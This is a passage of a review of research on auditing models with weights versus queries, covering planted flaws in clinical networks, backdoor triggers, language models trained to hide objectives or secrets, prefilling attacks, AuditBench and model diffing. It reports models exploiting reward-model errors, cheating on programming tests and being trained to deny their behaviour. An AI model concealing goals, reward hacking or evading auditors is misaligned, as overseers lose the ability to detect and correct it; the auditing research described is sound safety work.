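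The wording of the instructions made a larger difference than access did. With the weights in the prompt, no tools and a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined to name a biased group in all three runs, arguing that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it found the group in two of three runs, though it put the age boundary at 70. Using the one-sentence instruction for the baseline would have exaggerated the advantage of any analyst given better instructions.

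### Why predictions were enough

The calculator limited each piece of code to 60 seconds but did not limit the number of predictions. Astra ran 7 to 15 pieces of code per network. A network with 38,401 weights is small enough to run on millions of simulated patients in a minute, so each query took very little computing time.

The planted relationships would also have been easy to find with a small budget, because each query returned a number and each relationship affected many patients. Take one patient and set all ten laboratory values to 2. Predict the risk for this patient, then with each value raised to 8 in turn, then with each pair raised together. This takes $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ predictions and measures every possible interaction, as

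$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The result is about 1.58 for the planted pair and zero for the other 44 pairs. Another 30 predictions, with each laboratory value set to 1, 5 and 9, reveal the threshold, because $l_3$ has no effect between 1 and 5 but adds 2.7 between 5 and 9. The trained networks also contain accidental effects, but Liu and Yang report that these were typically around 0.3 to 0.5. An analyst could therefore find either relationship with fewer than 100 well-chosen predictions, but would want more to average over different patients.

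This calculation assumes the analyst knows which kinds of relationship to look for. An analyst who received only "high risk" or "low risk" would also need many more queries, because most of these changes would not alter the answer.

An earlier benchmark, FIND, published by Schwettmann and colleagues in 2023, had suggested that query-only analysts would struggle with details. In FIND, a language model queries artificial functions with known descriptions and has to describe what each one does. According to Liu and Yang, the model worked out much of a function's structure but described its overall behaviour better than its local details. Astra, by contrast, located thresholds accurately. Liu and Yang suggest that networks with few inputs and smooth outputs may make thresholds easier to locate. Astra is also much newer than any model available in 2023, so the difference in results can't be attributed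 to the functions alone.

### Flaws planted in models of real patients

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. The models were of four kinds, including neural networks and decision trees, and predicted death or disability from 25 facts about each patient. Liu and Yang then made 24 flawed copies. Eight underestimated the risk for some group, such as women with a particular loss of vision. Eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor so that, for example, drowsiness lowered the predicted risk. The other eight had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

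Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a calculator that returned only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on models that had one. The three runs on a model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 successes on 24 models. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task, also using only queries, found all 24. The script had an advantage because its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and devise its own search, although its prompt named the three kinds of flaw to report. Neither result shows how well queries would reveal a kind of flaw not named in advance.

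Astra listed 1,132 problems in total, including many that were not planted flaws. Of the problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these failures were real features of the model that were smaller than the test required or appeared only in some patients. About 15% of all checkable reports described something that the program did not find in the model.

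Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which would help someone reading a report on a flawed model. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, and the first item passed the test in only six of those runs. An auditor who didn't already know that a model was flawed could not have concluded that something serious was wrong just because Astra had listed a problem.

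This experiment provides little evidence about the value of weights. Astra received them for only two models, both clean neural networks. Its surrogates there explained 95.1% of the variation in the output, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang never compared the two kinds of access on finding flaws. Their design would not have allowed it, because the calculator added each flaw to the model's output, so a flawed copy had the same weights as the clean one.

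The stroke models also provide a small test of Olah's idea of microscope AI. Liu and Yang asked Astra to list relationships in the clean models that doctors would not expect, then checked them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen input pairs. A standard statistical search of the original patient records produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up. After Liu and Yang filtered both lists on the original records, the rates were 33% for Astra's list and 30% for the statistical search's. Most of the relationships that survived from Astra's list were also on the list from the statistical search.

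Astra's surrogates described these models accurately, so poor access is unlikely to be the main reason. The models had learned noise along with real patterns, so even a perfect description of their weights would have included that noise.

### A budget of 150 requests

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) gave the query-only analyst a much smaller budget. Its networks screen requests for head and neck radiotherapy. A request goes to a physicist if it breaks any of four written rules, such as by setting a spinal cord dose limit lower than the patient's anatomy allows. Otherwise it goes to automated planning.

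The researchers planted flaws through the training data. In 12 networks, one rule applied during training only when another did too, so the network could ignore the first rule without making mistakes. In three more, the spinal-cord threshold was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a hidden trigger. A request that names a missing body structure should go to a physicist, but these networks learned to let it through if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

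Claude Opus 5.5 received the written rules and the weights of each network, with no tools. It identified the flaw in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and in one of the three with a trigger. Without the weights, it could send each network up to three batches of 50 requests and see the score for each request. Nusrat and Nusrat tested this on one network for each ignored rule and one with the shifted threshold, and Claude found all five flaws with 117 to 150 requests. It also found one of the three triggers, but in a different network from the one it had solved with the weights. The queries took two to three minutes per network, but reading the weights usually took much longer.

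Healthy networks were harder to judge from the weights. Claude cleared two of five without prompting and a third only after the researchers forced it to answer. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. With queries, it correctly cleared the one healthy network it received, but one case is too little evidence to say that queries are better for this purpose.

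In their experiment with simulated patients, Liu and Yang say the radiotherapy analyst with queries did worse than the one with weights. The number of flaws found does not support this, but the query analyst's descriptions were less exact. Nusrat and Nusrat checked each claim by sampling requests from the region it described. They fully confirmed five of the 11 claims that Claude made from queries, compared with 32 of the 38 that Claude and other language models made from weights. With 150 requests and no code, Claude could find that a network ignored a rule but often could not identify exactly where the network went wrong.

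The trigger results do not show that 150 requests were too few. The treated volume ranges from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, and fewer than 100 requests spaced evenly across that range would include at least one in the trigger's window, provided each had a missing structure and broke no other rule. But Claude didn't know that the flaw was a window in the volume, and it had seven other inputs and three other rules to check. One of the networks had also learned a narrower trigger than intended, which rarely worked unless the jawbone lay entirely outside the treated volume.

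Much of the difference between these experiments comes from how much of the input space each flaw affects. The planted threshold in the simulated patients matters for about 40% of them, and the smallest planted flaw in the stroke models changes the prediction for 1%. The radiotherapy trigger affects at most one in 400 requests drawn evenly from the permitted ranges. With a broad flaw, raising one input at a time from almost any starting point also shows that something changes, but there are few signs of the trigger until a request falls within its window.

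More queries made even the triggers detectable, because the correct behaviour was written down. Nusrat and Nusrat ran about 400,000 requests through all 21 networks in the main test and compared the decisions with the four rules. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. An analyst looking for a hidden rule has no correct answers to compare with.

Simple programs that read the weights also did well. When a network ignores a rule, its first-layer weights on that rule's inputs tend to be small. A statistic based on this pattern identified every ignored rule. Another found the shifted thresholds, but neither found a trigger. The researchers chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, much as Liu and Yang did with their script.

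Repairing a network directly requires its weights. Claude corrected all 16 flaws it had found from the weights, changing a median of three numbers, although some repairs failed when the network ran with less precise arithmetic. Astra's repairs of the biased patient network only partly succeeded, and *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading and editing weights, also found that language models still lack the precision for targeted repairs. Uplift in recovering a network's rule does not measure the practical benefit of being able to edit the network.

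### Triggers and memorised strings

Triggers have also been difficult to recover from the weights of language models. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models of 190 million weights to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra was given the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one, but could not run code. It picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in seven of ten when it came at the end, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the keyword did. Its evidence was unusual weights for some rarely used tokens, which probably came from the gibberish rather than the trigger.

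A model trained to read weights can do better at detection. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about transformers of about 2,000 weights. The networks used in training had harmless defects but no backdoors. Shown one backdoored network and one clean one, the model rated the backdoored one more suspicious 93% of the time for a simple kind of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four kinds, including some designed to leave fainter traces in the weights. At a setting that caught 94% of the simple backdoors, the model also flagged 20% of clean networks.

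The oracle can flag a network as suspicious, but an analyst would still have to find the trigger. The trigger in these networks was a single token in a known position. An analyst who knew this could have queried the network with every token in the vocabulary, so good detection from the weights does not by itself show an advantage over queries.

In another experiment, researchers made the secret much harder to guess. They trained small networks to answer yes to 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and no to everything else. With strings of 28 digits, there are 268 million possibilities, and each search method could use about 2% of the computation needed to try them all. Random guessing with that much computation finds 0.3 of the 16 strings on average.

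When the wrong strings in training were mostly random, the best method found at least 9.5 of the 16 in every type of network. The most successful searches started from a string, changed one or two digits at a time, and kept any change that raised the network's score. This needs only queries that return the score, though some versions took their starting strings from the first-layer weights. Methods that used gradients to choose the changes did consistently worse.

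The researchers then also trained the networks to reject strings that differed from a secret in only a few digits. A near miss no longer had to score higher than a random string, so the searches could not rely on rising scores to lead them to a secret. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the best method now found between 0.25 and 4.25 of the 16 strings. This training was enough to make the secrets hard to extract, although nobody had deliberately hidden anything in the weights.

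Weights did give an advantage on larger versions with 64-digit strings and three hidden layers. Searches that adjusted inputs found essentially none of the 16 secrets, while reading strings directly from the first-layer weights found 1.5 on average. A transformer trained on thousands of similar networks with known secrets found 1.8 in its first 16 guesses and 3.3 in its first 1,024. On networks with 34-digit strings, the transformer and the search that started from first-layer weights each found fewer than 0.1 of the 16 on average. Trying all 17 billion inputs would find every one of those strings with queries alone, though slowly. With 64 digits there are about a billion times as many inputs, which is too many to try.

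## Language models with hidden objectives, secrets and habits

An analyst can query a conversational language model with any text, whereas a loan model or a radiotherapy network takes only a list of values. A single reply from the language model could reveal the whole hidden rule, so researchers usually train the model to deny its hidden behaviour before they ask anyone to find it. The success of the query-only baseline then depends less on the number of queries than on whether the analyst thinks of a kind of prompt that this training did not cover.

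### An auditing game with four teams

In 2025, four teams audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, after other researchers had given it a hidden objective. The training, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), began with invented documents about *reward models*, AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's replies during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It began to exploit the other five as well, and even new ones described in a news article in its prompt. This suggests that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. Further training taught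 it to hide the objective.

The auditing teams knew none of this. They had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other habits with the same cause. A correct report had to trace the habit to errors in reward models and name more than 90% of those errors. The times in the table measure how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors.

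| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, with sparse autoencoders | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | Weights, with sparse autoencoders | yes | 11 | 31 | yes |
| 3 | Weights, but used only queries | yes | 6 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | Queries | no | over 14 | over 70 | no |

Team 3's work shows that comparing Team 4 with the first two teams is not enough to conclude that internals made the difference. Team 3 had the weights, but its rules barred it from using sparse autoencoders, and in practice it only queried the model. It started the model's reply with a made-up private note about what the model "should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some of them mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these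 terms when another search, for the name of a fictional person, happened to turn up one of the invented documents.

Teams 3 and 4 both worked from queries, and their access differed mainly in the training data. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic. No team had the weights without the data, so the game did not test what internals contribute on their own. Anthropic's summary of the game, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calls data access crucial and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

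Without the data, Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits and never found their cause. It came close at times, such as when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But it could not rule out that the developers had trained each habit directly, whereas a team with the data could see that the training conversations contained no examples of some habits. Marks and colleagues are still confident that queries alone could have solved the task. Team 3's prompt brought up the Oxford study, and the model will describe that study, including all 52 errors, to anyone who asks. So Team 4's failure shows how hard it was to find the right question, and a different team might have found it.

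Team 1's time of 90 minutes is also weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. Anthropic had planned a single team with autoencoders, but one member, in New York, found the invented documents before most of the California-based team was awake. The organisers then split the team in two, with that person and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, selected after the fact. The rest of the group became Team 2, which used about three times as many researcher-hours as Team 3 did without autoencoders.

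### What the autoencoders contributed

The autoencoders gave the teams another way to read the training data. Analysts interpret an autoencoder feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, and here those passages came from the data the teams had received. Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." It then looked through almost 200 of the most active features until it found one whose passages were the invented documents.

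Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a semantic search, which uses a small separate language model to rank documents by how close their meaning is to the query. One of the invented documents came 20th, although only one in 10,000 documents in the collection was invented. This search never runs the model under audit, so it cannot reveal information hidden inside it. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only to text about badly behaved AI.

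The autoencoders did better when the analyst started from an example of the behaviour. A semantic search using a recipe with misplaced chocolate returns more recipes, but the features active while the model writes such a recipe include some about reward-model errors. Two of these features were active on 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. This is better evidence that the autoencoders detected something in the model, because those conversations had nothing to do with reward models. However, the researchers found these uses after the game, when they already knew what to look for. They say only further blinded games could show whether interpretability helps in practice.

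They also measured how often various prompts led the model to reveal its secret. With Team 3's made-up note, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or the training that uses them, even though the model had been trained not to confess under this kind of attack. When the prompt was plain text about an assistant behaving strangely, without the usual chat formatting, 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information. When the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the simulated user revealed the secret in 1.2% of cases and the assistant in 0.2%.

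At a rate of 11%, 26 samples give a 95% chance of at least one revealing reply, so the query budget did not limit an analyst who had the right prompt. Adding random noise to the activations, which requires white-box access, never raised the rate to 1%. Even at 1%, a 95% chance takes about 300 samples.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compares both kinds of access on three simpler secrets. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A second model follows an instruction in its prompt that is written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but refuses to reveal the instruction. A third has two versions, one that assumes the user is a woman and one that assumes the user is a man. Both give advice based on that assumption but deny knowing the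 user's gender. The Taboo word and the user's gender never appear explicitly in the training data, so the models have to infer them from the examples.

The analyst, a language model smaller than the one it audited, received one exchange with that model and the output of one technique. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The researchers told it what type of secret to look for, and for the Base64 setting they chose an analyst that could not decode Base64.

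The most successful black-box techniques included prefilling, which starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", and having the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. Long prompts full of examples in which an assistant breaks its promise to keep a secret had little effect. The white-box techniques included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a direct comparison between activations and the vectors that represent words.

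When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the two techniques that supplied part of the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time for both the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The white-box tools also improved on reading the exchange alone, but by less. Random guessing gets gender right half the time, so 90% is less impressive for gender than for a free-form instruction.

Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker white-box results to refusals. The model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations at all. On ordinary requests, where the model has to use the secret to answer, the logit lens and the autoencoders helped in most settings. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, before it had learned any secret. The output didn't help the analyst and was sometimes misleading, except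 in the Base64 setting, where the original model could already decode some instructions. This control shows that the tools found information specific to the secret. It doesn't show that queries couldn't have found the same information, because the analyst in this test had only one exchange to compare it with.

Taboo was the only setting where methods that use model internals, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, did best. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, so "My secret is:" often failed to elicit it. Cywiński and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of the setup, and asking for the word in another language worked noticeably better. The result is therefore weak evidence for using internals. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a person or a capable language model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the models for longer.

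### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

The auditing game tested one model, and a team could not repeat the audit once it had learned the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit any number of times. The benchmark's 14 hidden behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

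The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the assistant had it. Before any training against confession, the models trained on conversations admitted the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%, according to a summary of the work by Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One only had the models imitate examples of evasive replies. The other, KTO, also penalised confessions, and it produced models that confessed less often. Using every combination of planting method and confession training for each behaviour gave 56 models.

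The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the audited model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and a run succeeded if any of the ten was right. There were 16 runs per model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

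| Added to ordinary conversation | Uses internals | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | no | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | no | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | no | 51.6 |
| Four white-box tools, average | yes | 38–39 |
| Nothing | no | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user's messages or prefilling, with the agent's own prompts | no | 34.5–35.0 |
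| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | no | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3 |

The three best tools are *scaffolded*, which means that when the agent calls one, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, guided by a hint if the agent gives one. The tool runs them all and returns the replies. Without this help, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation.

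The four white-box tools in the average are the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, steering towards confession, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The 38–39% follows from the white-box results that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each type of model. So, leaving out steering towards honesty, these tools raised the success rate by about three percentage points over ordinary conversation.

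That small average combines very different results for different types of model. On models that had learned from documents and only imitated evasive replies, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same kind of hiding, and they lowered the success rate by three to four points on models trained with KTO. Testing only the first type of model would have shown a clear benefit from using internals.

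The scaffolded tools' results also depended on the training method. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, with an implied average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can produce another one when given plain text to continue. A real model with an unintended habit would probably not have been trained on a description of it. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

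These results compare the white-box tools with the scaffolded ones, but they don't show what internals would add to the best query-only method, because no configuration combined the two. The comparison was also uneven, because one call to a scaffolded tool can send 100 new prompts, whereas the autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles always used the same 50 general prompts. A white-box tool that let the agent choose from hundreds of prompts might have done better.

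AuditBench also has no null models for counting false alarms. An agent that made one correct guess and nine wrong ones scored the same as an agent that was sure of the answer, but an auditor of a real model would have to know which of the ten guesses to believe, if any.

A mistake in the first release shows that planted behaviours can come with accidental ones. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, the reply the model learned to produce was a user's message. The resulting models sometimes finished their reply and then invented the user's next message, which happened in a fifth of the transcripts the researchers checked. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments. The success rates here come from the corrected models. Before the correction, conversation alone reached about 37%, and the best scaffolded tools already exceeded 50%.

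### From a tool's output to the agent's answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on fixed prompts and asked a language model whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent, a difference the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason is that the agent made little use of some tools. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. For the behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably in models trained on documents, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. With prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

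A tool can also lead the agent to use methods that were working less often. Petri expands a list of written scenarios into long conversations, and most of its standard scenarios are about sabotage. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with reports used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Agents with the reports identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents that used conversation alone. But they recognised a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 runs, compared with 17. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it produced confessions to faults the models did not have.

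Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Its autoencoder features included one about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread evidence from queries. Petri's reports described one model becoming steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent took this for flattery.

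When a tool helped, it was usually by pointing the agent to a topic. In one set of runs, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when someone discussed specific laws. The agent found it in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with the autoencoders, which had listed features about AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion. The internals therefore provided a useful clue, but a varied set of prompts did so at least as well.

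None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave only praise to Anthropic researchers. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations.

AuditBench measures how well tools work when Claude Haiku 4.5 uses them. Much stronger agents are now available, and they would probably make better use of a list of autoencoder features. But they would also write better prompts, so it's hard to predict whether the uplift from the tools would rise or fall.

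### Comparing a model with the original

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed, which is called *model diffing*. The two models share much of the ordinary behaviour that would otherwise distract an agent, so comparing them filters it out. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that when the change was subtle, agents with access to both models did better than agents with only one. But on a model trained to behave in a secret way, the agents found real differences from the original and missed the intended one.

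Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, applied a white-box and a black-box form of diffing to AuditBench. The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the new ones. It then uses *singular value decomposition*, which writes the matrix of differences as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

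The method keeps only the first and largest piece. AuditBench's training to plant a behaviour could use up to 64 pieces in each matrix it changed, and the training against confession added more. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an earlier account of the technique, reports that the largest piece can preserve the planted behaviour while discarding the training against confession. In that case, an analyst can use the weights to produce a model that no longer hides its behaviour, and then query it.

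The black-box method works with the models' logits, their scores for each possible next word. A simple version adds a multiple of the difference between the two models to the new model's logits:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{original}}).$$

In an invented example, both models give the most likely next word a logit of 6. Fine-tuning raised the logit of "Russia" from 0 to 2, but it is still 55 times less likely than the top word, so an analyst would rarely see it. With $\alpha = 3$, the adjusted logit of "Russia" is $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$, while the other word stays at 6, so "Russia" is now about seven times more likely.

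The white-box method did substantially better than earlier techniques on the models trained on documents, but was close to the baseline on those trained on conversations. Naphade and colleagues report that the black-box method matched this performance on the same models using logits rather than weights. It also worked without the original model, by comparing the audited model with a reference given a safety prompt.

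Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, obtained a similar result with other models. Their method runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and lists the words whose logits fine-tuning raises most often. After fine-tuning on false claims about baking, for example, the logits of words such as "cake" and "culinary" rise even in unrelated passages. They compared this method with a tool that looks at differences in activations. An agent based on GPT-5 could query both models in every condition, and a grader scored its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent scored higher with the word list than with the activation tool's output at every mixture they tried, from pure fine-tuning data to one part fine-tuning data and two parts ordinary text. The activation tool depends on a strong signal, which ordinary text dilutes, while the logits show small changes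 even in words that the model would almost never choose.

Both of these methods count as black-box in their papers, but they require more than the replies a user sees. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with replies alone in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They improved a method that uses a language model to describe how two models behave differently. The improved method performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions were typically more abstract.

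In all these comparisons, access to the original model is a separate advantage, like access to the training data. If a white-box analyst has the weights of both models while the query-only analyst can query only the new one, the uplift will include any benefit from having the original model.

### Checking every condition and beneficiary

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a white-box test that requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour in advance. The auditor fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards that behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in a model that already has it. The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. However, testing many suspected behaviours takes many training runs.

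Queries have the same problem when a behaviour depends on a narrow condition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) consider models that secretly favour one person, but only under a particular condition. An auditor with a list of possible conditions and a list of possible beneficiaries could test every pair and see where the model's behaviour changes. The number of pairs is the product of the two lists' lengths, and each pair needs several conversations, for example 20 automated ones, because a model does not show its loyalty every time.

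With 50 conditions and 200 beneficiaries, an auditor would have to test 10,000 pairs, which takes 200,000 conversations at 20 per pair. The auditor also needs controls, because models without this loyalty sometimes give replies that look loyal. Running every pair on an unmodified model as well would double the total to 400,000. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for moderately long lists, and suggest testing the most plausible candidates first. Knowing the beneficiary would help most, leaving 50 pairs and 1,000 conversations before controls, compared with 200 pairs and 4,000 conversations if the auditor knew the condition instead.

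Adaptive querying can also reduce the number of conversations, but long lists of pairs would still require many. Suppose the right pair triggers the behaviour in half of all conversations, and any other pair produces a loyal-looking reply in 5%. The auditor could start with three conversations per pair and run the full 20 only for pairs with at least one suspicious reply. About 14% of the wrong pairs would go on to the second stage, so the total before controls would be about 59,000 conversations instead of 200,000. The auditor would miss the right pair one time in eight. The reduction is also much smaller than in the earlier group-testing example, where one input could test thousands of candidate trigger words at once. Here each conversation tests only one pair, unless the auditor can find prompts that combine several conditions without changing how the model responds to them.

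## How access, queries and computation trade against each other

Most of the experiments so far compared an analyst who had access to a model's internals with one who did not. This comparison doesn't show whether more queries would have made up for the missing access. Goyal and colleagues studied this by varying three resources together: the level of access, the number of queries and the analyst's computing capacity. Their analyst is a *probe*, a small neural network trained to carry out an audit, and its capacity is its number of parameters.

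### Level curves

The researchers first choose what the probe should find out and how to score it. They list several values for each resource and train a probe for every combination. A badly designed probe could make a resource look useless, so they repeat this with several designs and keep the best score for each combination. Finally, they draw *level curves*, which connect combinations with the same score, like contour lines on a map.

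On a plot of access against queries, each curve joins the points with equal scores. If one curve connects a point with much access and few queries to a point with little access and many queries, either resource can replace the other for that task. If the curves run parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't change the score. A researcher needs every level of access and the correct answers to draw the curves, so they have to do it in advance on fully open models.

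### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate how much a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps. The probe received between 4 and 100 inputs with the classifier's responses and had to estimate the gap for classifiers outside its training data.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the relevant information and the main limit is how many of them the analyst has. With 50 queries per group and approval rates near 50%, estimating the gap by subtracting one average from the other gives a standard error of ten percentage points,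 and halving that error takes four times as many queries.

The benefit of larger probes comes partly from the experiment's design. The summary given to the probe grows from 26 numbers for four queries to 5,450 for 100, which leaves the smallest probes with only one or two units per layer. Subtracting two averages doesn't require a probe.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measures how many queries an auditor needs to decide whether a fairness gap exceeds five percentage points. After each answer, the test compares the best explanation in which the gap exceeds five points with the best one in which it doesn't. It reports a violation when the first is 16 times as likely as the second, and clears the model when the second is about five times as likely as the first. For a model predicting Californians' incomes, with a true gap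 of nine points, the test took an average of 2,349 queries with decisions only and 708 with logits. For a model with a gap of 17 points, it took 191 and 77.

The two audits test different things, so comparing their query counts gives only a rough measure of how many queries logit access saves. The logit version compares average logits against its own threshold, and a different threshold would change how quickly it finishes. Richer outputs also didn't always help. Under a second fairness criterion, which considers only people whose income really was high, the decision-only audit usually found the Californian model fair, after an average of 2,711 queries, while the logit version was usually inconclusive.

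Other kinds of access can save queries without revealing anything inside the model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers an auditor who checks statistics that a model's owner has calculated. To detect a discrepancy of size $g$, the auditor needs on the order of $1/g^2$ random samples. An auditor who can choose the random numbers fed to the data generator needs only on the order of $1/g$ calls to it. For a discrepancy of 0.01, that is 100 calls instead of 10,000 samples, ignoring constant factors.

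An auditor who cannot query the model may be able to train a replica and query that instead. *Access Denied* (2025) found such audits reliable if the sample was enlarged to allow for training the replica. But they are likely to mislead if the auditor has the wrong model type, settings or training data.

### Substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. The probe took one input and the reported response, and classified whether they matched. Goyal and colleagues scored it by *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5.

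Probes given only the yes/no decision stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of training queries. Either answer is plausible for an unfamiliar model, so the output contains no sign of the substitution. Averaged over the other resources, the logit added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

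Queries may still help against a dishonest developer, despite the result at 0.50. The extra queries all went to the models used for training, and the probe judged each response from a new model separately. An analyst who could send many queries to the suspect model might notice that it refused one application and approved several nearly identical ones, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

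How much the hidden layers helped also depended on how carefully the cheating developer chose the substitute input. In the main experiment, the substitute was a nearby input that got the opposite decision with similar confidence. When it was instead the nearest input with the opposite decision, its logit was usually close to zero, and a probe given the logit could detect the substitution almost perfectly.

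### Lies

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

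The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes. Each level of access includes the ones before it. The hidden layer is close to the output.

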